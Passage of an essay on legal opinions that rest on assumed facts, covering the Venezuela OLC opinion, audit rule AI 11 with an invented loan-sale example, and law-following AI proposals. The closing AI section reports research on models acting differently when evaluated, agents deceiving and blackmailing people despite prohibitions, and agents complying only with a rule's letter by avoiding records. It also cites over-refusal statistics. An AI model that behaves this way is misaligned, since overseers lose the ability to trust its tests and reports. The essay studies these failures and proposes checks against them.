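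In the opening pages of *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela* (2025), the lawyers advised that the president could order the operation "based on the facts as explained to us on December 22, 2025". They wrote that he "could reasonably conclude" that it fell short of war, but did not conclude this themselves. They also relied on their earlier advice about the cartels, some of which probably concerned the boats. They noted that they "adopt rather than repeat" its analysis, and they assumed that the reader knew the facts behind it. The released opinion therefore omits some of its factual basis.

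Other facts in those pages are easy to trace. The lawyers cited BBC News, the Washington Post, the research group InSight Crime and the Atlantic Council think tank for the history of Colombia's FARC guerrillas and of the Cartel de los Soles, an alleged network of corrupt Venezuelan officers. An agent could open these sources in seconds, but they date from 2013 to 2020. They could show that the allegations had a history, but not what Maduro was directing in December 2025.

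The lawyers were unusually frank about Maduro's role in the cartel. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers*, a hostile but detailed reading, collects the passages. The lawyers wrote that Maduro "could be described as" the cartel's de facto leader, but also that the intelligence agencies had struggled to corroborate reports that he personally directed the trafficking. In a footnote they cited two Drug Enforcement Administration reports, neither of which listed him among the cartel's important members and one of which named someone else as its leader.

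They called the intelligence on Maduro's ties to armed conflict "somewhat contradictory", and inferred that they probably could not approve a lethal strike on him personally. They had received no intelligence that certain weapons in Venezuela would imminently be used against the United States. Military commanders had not advised them that Maduro was a direct or imminent threat to US forces.

The 2025 lawyers did better than those who wrote the Zubaydah memo, because they wrote down the contrary evidence and let it limit one conclusion. An agent reading the opinion would find the red flags in its text. A critic in Lawfare called the opinion's argument "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that its maker doesn't care whether it is true. Even if that is fair to the legal argument, it fits the factual passages badly, because lawyers who did not care about the truth would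 have had little reason to mention the footnoted reports.

Evidence that Maduro was not the cartel's leader would have weakened the opinion but probably not changed its conclusion, since he was still under indictment. Under the lawyers' approach, the president needed a national interest, and they offered several, including the severity of the charges and the likelihood that Maduro would resist arrest. That test does little to restrain a president, and Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?* questions whether OLC's view on such an operation matters at all.

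The facts about scale mattered more, and some of them were assumed. According to the Associated Press report in Newsday, the lawyers "were told to assume" that as many as 200 armed guards might be protecting Maduro. Officials had also told them of up to 75 anti-aircraft sites along the route. These pessimistic assumptions made it harder to conclude that the operation was not a war, so that conclusion would be safer if there were only 50 guards. An agent should notice whether an error in an assumed fact would strengthen or weaken the conclusion, as it should with Brenlow's debt.

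The conflict could last longer than the opinion assumed. OLC relied on the plans described to it on 22 December, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, and those plans did not appear to amount to war. Soon after the raid, Trump spoke of controlling Venezuela's government and oil industry, potentially for years, and the administration suggested that it might attack again. If officials already intended this in December, they left something important out of the briefing. If they decided on it later, the opinion was accurate for the raid but does not cover what followed. An agent asked in February to support a second operation under the same opinion should have looked for a new opinion.

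### Who decides, and whether it is true

Lawyers defend these arrangements by arguing that some facts are for an elected leader to determine. They can cite *Martin v. Mott* (1827), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether the danger of invasion justifies calling out the militia, and that his decision binds everyone else. The argument also has practical support, since voters can remove a president or prime minister who judges badly, but not the lawyers. The leader sees intelligence from every agency and may have to decide before the evidence is complete. Deciding whether a threat is serious enough for war also requires a judgment, not found in any archive, about how much risk a country should bear.

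Lawyers are also poorly placed to second-guess the president. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has no spies or satellites, and it could hardly advise on foreign events if it refused to accept official accounts of them. OLC's *Status of Taliban Forces Under Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention* (2002) was typically cautious. It assumed that the Defense Department's facts were accurate and concluded on that basis that the president had "reasonable factual grounds to determine" that no Taliban fighter was entitled to prisoner-of-war status. Just Security contrasts the Venezuela opinion with earlier ones in which OLC itself decided that an operation was not a war. That criticism is fair for opinions on war powers, but OLC had already left a determination to the president in the Taliban case more than twenty years earlier.

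Critics reply that a leader's determination is not evidence, because the power to decide a question does not make the answer correct, and a leader who wants to use force has a stake in the answer. His statement should change a reader's mind only to the extent that he is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a reader thinks a breach is 50% likely before hearing from him. If the leader would announce a breach 95% of the time when there was one and 90% of the time when there was not, his announcement raises the probability only to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%. A report from an inspector who reports a breach in 80% of true cases and 20% of false ones would raise it from 50% to 80%.

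The leader's statement would be much more reliable if he had first asked his analysts for the case against it. The Inquiry's complaint about the missing advice in 2003 matters because a written account of Blair's reasons would have shown whether he had weighed the inspectors' reports or repeated a view he had held for months.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, and the wording of the law often shows which one matters. Some rules apply when the president *determines* that something is so. The determination is then what matters legally, and an agent can confirm it by finding the signed document. The act may be lawful even if the boat, the cartel or the invasion is not as described, at least unless the president made the determination in bad faith. Other rules apply when something *is* so. Under resolution 1441, the breach was Iraq's false statements and failure to cooperate,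 and no clause made it depend on what a British prime minister thought. If Iraq had in fact complied, Blair's sincere belief would not have created a breach. Brummell's letter treated the resolution as the first kind of rule by calling the existence of a breach a judgment for the Prime Minister. Many international lawyers thought that if anyone had the right to make that judgment, it was the Security Council.

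A leader who has the right to decide can still be asked for his reasons. Engelmayer's order in the boat-strike case is a modest example. The government had assured him that access to the opinion was "limited and strictly controlled". He thought the Pentagon lawyer's declaration raised more questions than it answered, and asked for names, dates, purposes and "the basis on which these factual determinations have been made". He let the government answer in private, so secrecy was no obstacle. Nobody asked Blair for as much in March 2003, although the fact at stake was far more important than who had read an opinion.

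### What a search of the files could settle

The facts in these opinions range from a package in a boat's hold to the existence of a war. An agent with access to the right records could settle some of them, reduce the uncertainty about others, and help little with the rest.

| Assumed fact | Records that bear on it | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A boat carried cocaine | Surveillance video, recovered packages, statements by survivors | Much of it, if the boat sank with its cargo |
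| The boat worked for a named cartel | Registration, past routes, intercepted messages | Whether everyone on board knew |
| The intelligence agencies believe something | The assessment, its date and any dissent | Whether the agencies are right |
| Iraq failed to cooperate fully | The inspectors' reports | How serious the failure was |
| The president made a determination | The signed document | Whether what he determined is true |
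| The cartels mean to kill Americans | Intercepted messages, testimony | Most of it, since profit explains the same conduct |
| The United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels | Records of clashes, and of how the groups are organised | Whether the violence meets the legal test |

The intelligence row may be the most useful. An agent cannot discover what Maduro ordered, but it can compare an official's claim about what the agencies think with what they wrote. The administration claimed that Maduro was directing Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, but the agencies had advised in a National Intelligence Council memorandum, now public, that his government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. A lawyer who received the claim could have found the memorandum and asked why the two differed. An agent given the British government's public statements in 2003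 could have checked whether the underlying assessments were as certain as the statements.

The boats are harder to check because the strike destroys much of the evidence. Afterward, an agent might have only the video and any debris that floated. It would learn more before the strike, from the tracking data and the reason somebody had put the boat on a list. If the file contained no reason, the agent would know that nobody had recorded the cargo, but it could not conclude that the boat was empty.

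To decide whether a state is in an armed conflict with a non-state group, lawyers generally ask how intense the fighting is and how well organised the group is. An agent could count the clashes between cartels and Mexican soldiers, and any between cartels and American forces before September 2025. It might find a great many of the first and almost none of the second. Lawyers would still disagree over whether fighting against Mexico can put the United States in an armed conflict, and whether selling cocaine counts as an attack. The plaintiffs in the boat-strike suit say that no such conflict exists or could exist, and they would say so even if they accepted all the Pentagon's records of what the boats carried.

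## The audit rule that requires testing the facts given to a lawyer

In the United States, when a company relies on a legal opinion to justify taking loans off its balance sheet, its auditor must test the facts that the company gave the lawyer. In March 2003, by contrast, nobody in London had the job of comparing the Prime Minister's view of Iraq with the inspectors' reports.

### Selling loans so that creditors cannot reach them

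A finance company that lends to car buyers may sell the loans to investors to raise cash. If the sale is genuine, the company no longer owns the loans and can remove them from its balance sheet. But a deal that the parties call a sale may really be borrowing, with the car loans as security. In that case, if the company went bankrupt, its other creditors could try to claim the loans.

Under the accounting rule, the company must have put the loans "presumptively beyond the reach of the transferor and its creditors", even in bankruptcy. Accountants call this the isolation criterion, and it is one of several conditions for treating a transfer as a sale. A lawyer usually has to say whether a bankruptcy court would treat the deal as a sale rather than a loan, and whether the court would merge the seller's assets with those of an affiliated buyer, which lawyers call substantive consolidation.

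The auditor is an outside accountant who reports on whether the company's financial statements follow the accounting rules. Few auditors could answer either legal question, but they can see the company's contracts, ledgers and bank statements. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Interpretations of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, an auditor may not need a legal opinion for a routine transfer that leaves the seller with no further involvement in the loans. For more complicated deals, the auditor usually cannot get persuasive evidence without one.

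### Which text is in force

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's association, issued the interpretation on these opinions in 2001. According to the notice *AITF issues new auditing interpretation related to SFAS No. 140*, it interpreted Statement on Auditing Standards 73, on using the work of a specialist, and replaced a version from early 1998. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the audits of US public companies, took over the underlying standard in 2003 and now calls the interpretation AI 11, where "AI" stands for auditing interpretation.

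AI 11 requires the auditor to understand the lawyer's assumptions and to "make appropriate tests of any information that management provides to the legal specialist". The duty to test covers information the lawyer indicates he relied on.

In 2017 the PCAOB proposed to rescind AI 11, but it kept the interpretation with minor corrections after commenters objected that auditors still used it, according to its *Amendments to Auditing Standards for Auditor's Use of the Work of Specialists* (2018). The PCAOB's *Auditing Interpretations* still lists it for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. An auditor who does not apply it must be prepared to explain how they otherwise complied with the standard.

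Parts of AI 11 are out of date. It cites an accounting standard that the Financial Accounting Standards Board has since amended and moved into Topic 860 of its rulebook. Some of its model wording for banks refers to a federal regulation that changed in 2010. An agent should not copy that wording into a new letter, but the duty to test management's information does not depend on the wording.

The 2018 amendments also added an appendix on companies' specialists to the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence. The appendix explicitly covers opinions on the isolation of transferred assets, among other things. It widened the auditor's duties for fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2020.

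| Part of the specialist's work | Auditor's duty before | Auditor's duty now |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the company | Make appropriate tests | Test its accuracy and completeness |
| Data from elsewhere | None stated | Evaluate its relevance and reliability |
| Assumptions | Understand them, and judge whether they are reasonable only for fair values | Judge whether all the significant ones are reasonable |
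| Methods | Understand them | Judge whether they suit the accounting rules |

The amount of evidence the auditor needs now depends on the risk of a material error in the accounts, the specialist's skill, the company's ability to influence the specialist, and how much the audit conclusion rests on the specialist's work.

The AICPA still writes the standards for most other US audits. In its 2018 comparison, the PCAOB described the AICPA's rule as similar to the international one, under which the auditor, to the extent necessary, evaluates the specialist's competence and objectivity and understands the work. The AICPA amended its rules in 2021 through Statement on Auditing Standards 144, but CPA Practice Advisor (2021) describes that statement as guidance on accounting estimates, with a particular focus on pricing services, so it has little bearing on an opinion about bankruptcy.

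### One sale, step by step

In this invented example, Hollin Auto Credit, a listed company, has 5,000 car loans worth $100 million. It sells them to Hollin Funding, a wholly owned subsidiary set up so that it is unlikely ever to go bankrupt. Hollin Funding resells the loans to investors for $90 million in cash and keeps the right, worth $10 million, to whatever the loans bring in after the investors have received their share. It passes the cash to Hollin.

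Hollin's lawyer writes that, if Hollin went bankrupt, a court would treat its transfer to Hollin Funding as a sale and would not merge the two companies' assets. The letter assumes four facts, all of which came from Hollin's finance director.

| Assumption | Records that test it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hollin received fair value for the loans | Bank statements and Hollin Funding's capital accounts | $90 million in cash and $10 million in capital |
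| The schedule to the contract lists the loans sold | The loan system and the borrowers' signed contracts | All 5,000 match |
| Hollin Funding keeps its money and books separate | Both companies' bank accounts, ledgers and minutes | Separate |
| Hollin has not promised to cover the investors' losses | The sale agreement, correspondence, and payments after the sale | A side letter promises to buy back any loan that is 90 days overdue |

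Under AI 11, when the buyer is a wholly owned subsidiary, the change in its capital accounts plus any other payment is generally enough evidence of fair value. Hollin owns all of Hollin Funding, so the $10 million it did not receive in cash still belongs to it. If another investor owned 20% of Hollin Funding, only $8 million of the new capital would be Hollin's, and it would have received $98 million for loans worth $100 million. The auditor might then need further evidence that the price was adequate.

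The loan schedule is the easiest assumption for software to test. AS 1105 allows an auditor to examine every item where the procedure can be automated effectively, so a program could match all 5,000 loans. But if Hollin supplies bank data that it received electronically, the auditor must also understand how Hollin received and stored it, and either test whether Hollin changed it or test the controls that would prevent changes. An AI agent that reads bank statements from a shared folder has the same problem, because the statements could have been changed before the agent read them.

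The auditor cannot settle the fourth assumption by asking the finance director to confirm it. "Inquiry of company personnel, by itself, does not provide sufficient audit evidence" to support a conclusion, according to a note in AS 1105. An officer's certificate alone would therefore not be enough, although it is often all the lawyer has.

Once the auditor finds the side letter, AS 1105 requires the auditor to resolve the inconsistency and decide whether it affects the rest of the audit. The auditor might check whether Hollin made similar promises in earlier sales, and would have reason to doubt the director's other statements. The next step is to have Hollin show the letter to its lawyer. If the lawyer concludes that the promise is too limited to turn the sale into a loan and reissues the opinion on the corrected facts, the auditor could use the new opinion.

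If the lawyer will not reissue the opinion, Hollin is left with the old one, which covers a sale without a buy-back promise, though the actual sale included one. Under AI 11, a letter that is effectively limited to "facts and circumstances that are not applicable to the transaction" is not persuasive evidence. The auditor should consider any other evidence, but there will rarely be enough without a usable legal opinion. Hollin would then have to put the $100 million of loans back on its balance sheet and show the investors' $90 million as debt. If it refused, the auditor would consider a qualified report, which objects to that item, or an adverse one, which rejects the statements as a whole.

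A court might still rule that the deal was a sale, but the accounting rule puts the burden of proof on the company, so the loans go back on its balance sheet if the question is unresolved.

The opinion may also go out of date. If Hollin sells more loans next year and says the structure is the same, the auditor must consider whether it needs an updated opinion, because the law or the relevant facts may have changed. A lawyer's memorandum about a hypothetical sale is generally not enough unless a lawyer confirms that its conclusions apply to the completed sale.

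### Where the auditor stops

Some commenters on the PCAOB's 2017 proposal said that auditors were not qualified to evaluate other professions' work, and two feared that auditors would have to redo it. The Board kept the duty to evaluate a specialist's assumptions and methods, but removed the word "test" everywhere except for data that the company had produced, and said that the auditor need not reperform the specialist's work. Hollin's auditor therefore has to find out whether a buy-back promise exists, but not how a bankruptcy judge would treat it.

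Under this division, a lawyer's disclaimer does not necessarily prevent an auditor from using the opinion. The PCAOB gives the example of a specialist whose report indicates that the calculations used information from management. The auditor may still be able to use the report, because the auditor has to test that information anyway. An auditor would learn which facts to check from a statement like Dechert's, that it had made no independent investigation.

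The auditor does judge whether the lawyer's conclusion is firm enough, because the accounting rule requires reasonable assurance that the loans are out of creditors' reach. Under AI 11, the auditor can accept an opinion that the transfer "would be considered to be a sale", but not one that it "should be considered a sale", or one that uses "more likely than not" or "reasonable basis to conclude". King & Spalding's "should" opinion for Long Term Capital and KPMG's "more likely than not" opinion for Blum would both have failed this test, though they were written for a different purpose.

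Even this reading takes some legal knowledge. An opinion that a transfer is either a sale or a grant of security is normally not enough for the auditor, though it can be for certain sellers whose receivers have no power over assets pledged as security. The auditor must also consider whether the lawyer has experience of bankruptcy law and how any limitations in the opinion affect it.

The auditor also needs the lawyer's written permission to use the opinion, and the client must get it. Permission to "use but not rely on" the opinion is inadequate. Brenlow's lawyers said that only Ostrander Bank could rely on their letter, so an auditor could not use it as evidence on isolation, however good its reasoning. If the lawyer refuses permission, the auditor should consider qualifying the report or declining to give an opinion on the accounts. In AI 11's model permission letter, the lawyers let the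 auditor use the opinion as evidence but accept no duty to the auditor.

The company's in-house lawyer may write the opinion. The auditor must assess whether the company can significantly affect the lawyer's judgment, for example through a fee that depends on the outcome. If it can, the auditor may still use the opinion but needs more evidence. The courts in Blum's case were stricter about KPMG's conflict of interest.

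The PCAOB treats income tax as a specialised area of accounting, so an auditor may not rely solely on a lawyer's opinion about it and must make his own evaluation. Whether the auditor checks only the facts or also the law therefore depends partly on what he is competent to judge. If an AI agent with a good knowledge of bankruptcy law doubts a lawyer's reasoning, it can put its question to the lawyer, as Hollin's auditor would with the side letter. One could argue that the agent should judge the reasoning itself, but a supervisor can spot a wrong sum more easily than a wrong reading of a statute, and a lawyer who reconsiders an opinion remains responsible for it.

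### How an AI agent's position differs

PCAOB and US Securities and Exchange Commission rules require an auditor to be independent of the company. But an agent working for Hollin's finance director takes instructions from the person whose statements it would be testing. The difference matters most when the evidence is outside the company's files. The auditor can write to the investors and ask them to confirm directly whether Hollin promised them anything else, while the agent may have no authority to contact them.

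The auditor's duties also come from outside the company, so Hollin cannot waive them to save time or money. Under PCAOB guidance, an auditor should consider withdrawing if a company breaks the accounting-control provisions of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a federal anti-bribery law, and does not deal with the breach properly. These standards bind only accountants, so an AI agent's instructions would have to require it to check, and its principal may be able to change those instructions.

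A listed company needs a clean audit report, and its auditor can withhold one. Hollin's auditor can decline to endorse the way Hollin accounts for the sale without cancelling the sale, and investors can read the reasons. But if an agent declined to process the sale, the finance director could give the task to an employee, and nobody outside Hollin would know.

An agent preparing the transfer could find the side letter before the sale, while Hollin could still drop the promise or ask its lawyer whether the opinion allowed for it. Hollin's auditor would probably find the letter months after the sale, when the main remedy is to correct the accounts.

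## What AI developers and researchers have proposed and measured

Some legal scholars want designers to give agents a duty to obey the law that a principal like Hollin's finance director could not remove. An agent with that duty could apply the law correctly and still do something illegal if the facts its principal reported were wrong.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that designers build agents to be loyal to their principals only within the law. The article contrasts such an agent with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves its principal's interests overall. A henchman working for drug dealers might keep to the speed limit, but only because a police stop would be worse for the dealers than a slow delivery.

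O'Keefe and colleagues aim their proposal mainly at government, where legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits. In one of their examples, a US president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her election rival, and they hack his campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier would have had a duty to disobey that order. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the government test AI agents before giving them sensitive work, and use only those that reach a minimum score. They are unsure what the law should require of private companies.

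More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a University of Cambridge workshop in August 2025, which three of the article's four authors helped to organise. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), participants reached little consensus, but few disputed that the threat of liability would deter AI government agents less than human ones.

The agents in the bus example didn't need to check records, because no plausible fact would have made the killing lawful. But the lawfulness of drawing down Brenlow's loan depends on how much the company already owes. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a more ordinary case in which a company founder has one agent collect data from websites and another write forecasts for investors, with no human oversight. He notes that whether the forecasts amount to fraudulent misrepresentation depends partly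 on the facts.

### A forged doctor's note

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who must take a medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. When he is disrespectful to a guard, the warden punishes him by forging a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to withhold the medicine. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but the article argues that he would have no remedy if an AI agent ran the prison and did the same. It concludes that only agents that reliably follow the law should hold such posts.

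An AI warden that follows the law would refuse to forge the note. If a human warden forges it and the pharmacist is an AI agent, the agent receives a note that seems to come from the doctor, and pharmacists normally act on doctors' instructions. The agent could follow the law as it understood it and still damage the prisoner's eyesight.

The agent might not even have broken a rule. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that prisoners ordinarily have no constitutional claim when staff accidentally fail to treat them, and they apply this to medical staff deceived by an AI warden. The note is a representation, like the certificate from Brenlow's chief financial officer. The agent could have prevented the harm only by checking the note against the doctor's own records or by asking the doctor.

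The article ends with ten research questions, including which laws agents should follow and how strictly. None is about when an agent should check the facts. One mentions the difficulty of predicting how a law will apply to "a given fact pattern", which treats the facts as settled.

### Consulting a lawyer or predicting a court

The proposal is more useful to an agent that is unsure about the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent should probably consult human lawyers in some situations, but that doing so for every legal question would make it much less efficient. They expect specialist AI lawyers will eventually be able to advise other agents quickly.

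A lawyer's answer would still depend on the facts the agent passed on. If the agent handling Brenlow's loan asked whether the company could borrow $4 million and repeated the officer's figure for existing debt, it would get the same answer as before. Fast legal advice would help more if the agent sent both the $5 million figure from the certificate and the $7 million figure from the ledger. The lawyer could then say whether the difference mattered and whether the charter excluded any of the debt.

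When the law is unclear, an agent could rely on its own reading, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach "radically unorthodox" conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to ignore the agent's chances of bribing a judge, illegally hiding evidence, committing perjury or getting a presidential pardon, since none of these affects whether the act is legal.

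Under the restriction on hiding evidence, an agent that has found $7 million of debt in the ledger should not predict the court's ruling from the officer's certificate, because that prediction would be right only if the court never saw the ledger. The agent has to predict how a court would rule if it knew everything the agent knows. The restriction does not cover how hard the agent should look for further evidence.

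Predicting court decisions also fails where no court is likely to rule, as with much of OLC's advice. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require the executive branch to use agents that would sometimes refuse to follow the president's interpretation of the law, which normally binds the whole branch. An agent that questioned only the facts would conflict less with the president's authority. In 2002, for example, an agent could have told OLC that interrogators were pouring more water than the CIA had described, without disputing OLC's reading of the torture statute. The conflict would return under laws that let the president determine the facts.

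The proposal also doesn't specify how sure an agent must be that an act is lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent should sometimes be able to take an action it predicts may be unlawful, because people often cannot tell in advance how a law will apply. In the earlier calculation, an opinion and its doubtful facts left an act between 76% and 96% likely to be lawful. An agent that had to be 90% sure could not tell from that range whether to proceed.

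The workshop also discussed letting an agent leave a decision to a person when it is uncertain, which some researchers call "algorithmic resignation". This works badly when that person is the source of the doubtful fact. For example, if an agent handed the Hollin sale back to the finance director, the decision would go to the person who had left out the promise to buy back loans.

An agent can also discriminate when it refuses requests. Lawfare gives the example of an agent that has learned that men commit more violent crime than women, and so refuses a man's request that it would grant to a woman. An agent could also learn to doubt some people's factual claims more than others', and demand records from one borrower while taking another's word. Applying the same check to every claim of the same kind would reduce that risk.

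### Whether the agent knew, or should have known

Many laws apply only to someone who acted with a particular state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, and people disagree about whether an AI system can have one. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law has several workable ways to judge this but do not choose between them.

Workshop participants compared two approaches to determining a person's or AI system's state of mind. Realists look for the state of mind that the person or system actually has, while interpretivists attribute whatever state of mind best explains the behaviour. The participants split evenly over which approach suits people, but most favoured some form of interpretivism for AI systems.

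If an agent added up $7 million of debt in the ledger, left the total out of its report to the bank and drew down the loan, an interpretivist would readily conclude that it knew about the debt, because that best explains its behaviour. If the agent had access to the ledger but never opened it, there would be no such behaviour to interpret. The agent did not know about the debt, so the harder question is whether it was negligent not to look.

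Research on juries suggests that a jury might not blame an AI agent for failing to check the facts assumed in a legal opinion, even if the check would have taken seconds. According to Lawfare, jurors deciding whether someone was negligent in not taking a precaution give much more weight to how common the precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. Most scholars think they should do the opposite. Lawyers and their readers rarely check the facts assumed in an opinion. One study found that large language models, the AI systems that most current agents run on, share the jurors' tendency, so an AI system asked to judge the agent's conduct might not blame it either.

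Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the workshop, has proposed judging AI systems by their results. A system would have acted unreasonably if its injury rate were higher than the combined rate for humans and AI systems doing the same kind of thing. If treasurers and agents together breached their companies' debt limits in 1% of drawdowns, an agent that did so in 3% would fail the test, however common its methods were. The standard would become stricter as agents that checked the ledger lowered the combined rate. But applying it requires a count of injuries, and nobody keeps one for legal opinions based on false facts.

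Another approach borrows from fiduciary law, which requires people such as trustees and company directors to put someone else's interests first. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that AI chatbots met the traditional conditions for such duties, and some pointed out that an agent usually serves several people with conflicting interests. If Hollin's agent owed its loyalty to the company, it would have good reason to tell someone besides the finance director about the side letter. Its authority would determine whom it should tell, and fiduciary law alone does not show that it could tell anyone outside the company.

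### Instructions from AI companies

Some companies already tell their models to avoid illegal acts. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a principle from the 2023 version of the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, which favours the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". They also quote the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, which prohibit models from engaging in illegal activity or directly taking illegal actions. Companies revise these texts, and Kolt cites a later constitution that Anthropic published on 21 January 2026.

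The two quoted rules would treat the drawdown of Brenlow's loan differently. Anthropic's 2023 principle compares responses by how closely they are associated with illegal activity, and drawing down an approved loan has no such association unless the agent has seen the ledger. OpenAI's rule forbids the illegal act itself. Read literally, it would apply even if the agent were honestly mistaken about the debt, but the agent could not then obey it without checking. Neither rule specifies when the agent should check.

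According to O'Keefe and colleagues, European officials considered a broader standard in the second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from 2024, which listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies that could make a model dangerous. The draft defined lawlessness as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties of people in a similar position, or to the interests that the law protects. Comparing an AI agent to people in a similar position would suit cases like Brenlow's, because one could ask what a careful treasurer with the ledger open would have done.

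Developers test whether their models refuse improper requests and how often they refuse acceptable ones. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures for GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model, which refused between 85% and 99% of the requests it should have refused and between 15% and 29% of those it should have answered. The requests a model should refuse in these tests are improper in themselves. Nothing in the treasurer's instruction to draw down an approved loan would look improper, so a model could do very well on such a test and still miss a false debt figure.

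### Agents that only appear to obey

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts that legal systems could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. Spain already does something similar with investment funds, which can be sued or fined in their own names. But she doubts that designers can make an agent reliably obey the law, and argues that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason to think that aligning an agent with law is easier than aligning it with human values.

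O'Keefe and colleagues could reply that their main argument is about legitimacy, since legislatures make laws in public while a company chooses its model's values. That explains why law may be a better target than company-chosen values, but it does not solve the reliability problem. They accept that agents will not follow the law by default and that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably obey any set of constraints.

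Hernandez Delgado also distinguishes the letter of a law from its spirit. An agent that aims only to satisfy the wording may look for loopholes. For example, the customary rule for closing opinions depends on what lawyers actually know, so an agent could comply with its wording by never opening a record that might contradict the client. An agent that understood the rule's purpose would not do this, but she argues that judging purposes requires the moral and social understanding that the proposal was meant to avoid relying on.

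Her most serious worry is that an agent may obey the law only while it is being tested. She cites 2024 experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour to pass. She also cites 2025 experiments by Anthropic, in which agents deceived and blackmailed people without being told to, often despite explicit prohibitions. Under the plan to admit agents to government work according to a test score, an agent might check every assumption against the records during the test and skip this check at work. She proposes a legal compliance benchmark that would look for such differences, along with monitoring after deployment.

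Monitoring factual checks would be easier than monitoring most legal behaviour, because the ledger system records when an agent opens a ledger. A supervisor could use that record to see whether the agent had read the ledger before making the payment, but not whether it had understood what it read.

### Mistakes by legal agents

AI systems have become much better at legal tests. Lawfare reports that GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a widely used set of legal tasks. GPT-3.5 earned nothing above a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But in a law exam, students work out what follows from the facts they are given, so a high grade is weak evidence that a system would notice if one of those facts were false.

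Lawfare lists "factuality" among the qualities for evaluating legal AI, but uses the word in a narrower sense than usual, to mean that an answer comes from a verifiable source that the reader can look up. An agent that said Brenlow owed $5 million and cited the officer's certificate would meet that definition, although the figure was wrong.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, examined both agents' answers and how the agents reached them. They collected 3,414 problems in Chinese law and tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on them. Legal experts checked the reference answers and a checklist of possible errors for each problem. Another AI model then read the full record of each attempt and marked the errors it found.

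The checklist covers 27 kinds of error. Some are about the law, such as citing a case that does not exist or missing a deadline. Others are about the case, such as inventing facts or leaving out important ones. The rest come from how the agent works, such as reaching a conclusion too early, misreading a search result or forgetting what the user said earlier.

| Model and agent software | Runs with any error | Runs with an error about the law or the case | Runs with an error in the agent's working method |
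|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with ReAct | 89.0% | 87.9% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with LawThinker | 90.9% | 90.0% | 46.2% |
| LRAS, a legal agent model, largest version | 91.1% | 90.9% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with LawThinker | 98.7% | 94.4% | 93.1% |

The first row is the best overall result of the 18, and the last row is the worst. These results don't represent error rates for ordinary legal work, because the researchers kept only those fixed-answer questions that six other models had each failed all four times, and a run counts as faulty if it contains even one minor error. The best runs contained, on average, about 28% of the applicable kinds of error about the law or the case.

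On questions with fixed answers, agents that chose the right answer still made at least one error about the law or the case 68% of the time, and at least one error in their working method 37% of the time. The rate of method errors ranged from 7% to 85% depending on the model and software, while the rate of errors about the law or the case stayed between 61% and 78%.

Someone who asks an agent whether the facts in an opinion are correct learns little from a plain yes. The agent might have read the wrong year's ledger and been right by luck. If it also gave the file name, date and sum, the reader could find the mistake quickly.

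Zhou and colleagues also found that some errors tend to occur together. Agents that got a deadline wrong also chose the wrong way to appeal 2.82 times as often as chance would predict. They suggest using common errors as a warning of rarer ones. Similarly, a supervisor who finds one wrong date in an agent's report could recheck all the others.

The benchmark covers only Chinese law and agents working alone, and Zhou and colleagues expect that newer models may perform differently. It also treats the facts in each problem as correct, so an agent loses marks for inventing a fact but never has a client's false statement to discover. The benchmark can therefore show that an agent tends to mishandle facts, but not whether it would catch a false one.

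### A test with a false assumption

Neither the workshop proceedings nor *LexAgentHallu* reports a test in which an agent receives a legal opinion and files that contradict it. Researchers could build one fairly easily by giving agents the Brenlow letter and the instruction to draw down $4 million, and varying only the company's records.

| Brenlow's records | Is the loan within the $10 million limit? | Mistake the test could reveal |
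|---|---|---|
| The ledger shows $5 million | Yes | Raising an alarm when nothing is wrong |
| The ledger shows $5.5 million | Yes | Treating a harmless error as a breach |
| The ledger shows $7 million | No | Missing the false figure, or noticing it and borrowing anyway |
| The ledger shows $7 million, including $2 million of shareholder loans that the charter excludes | Yes | Reading the ledger without the charter |
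| There is no ledger | Unknown | Taking the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation |

The researchers would need to record separately whether the agent opened the ledger, whether it reported the discrepancy and whether it drew down the loan. An agent that never looked needs different instructions from one that found the $7 million, mentioned it in its working notes and borrowed anyway. Both would get the same final score if it counted only unlawful loans.

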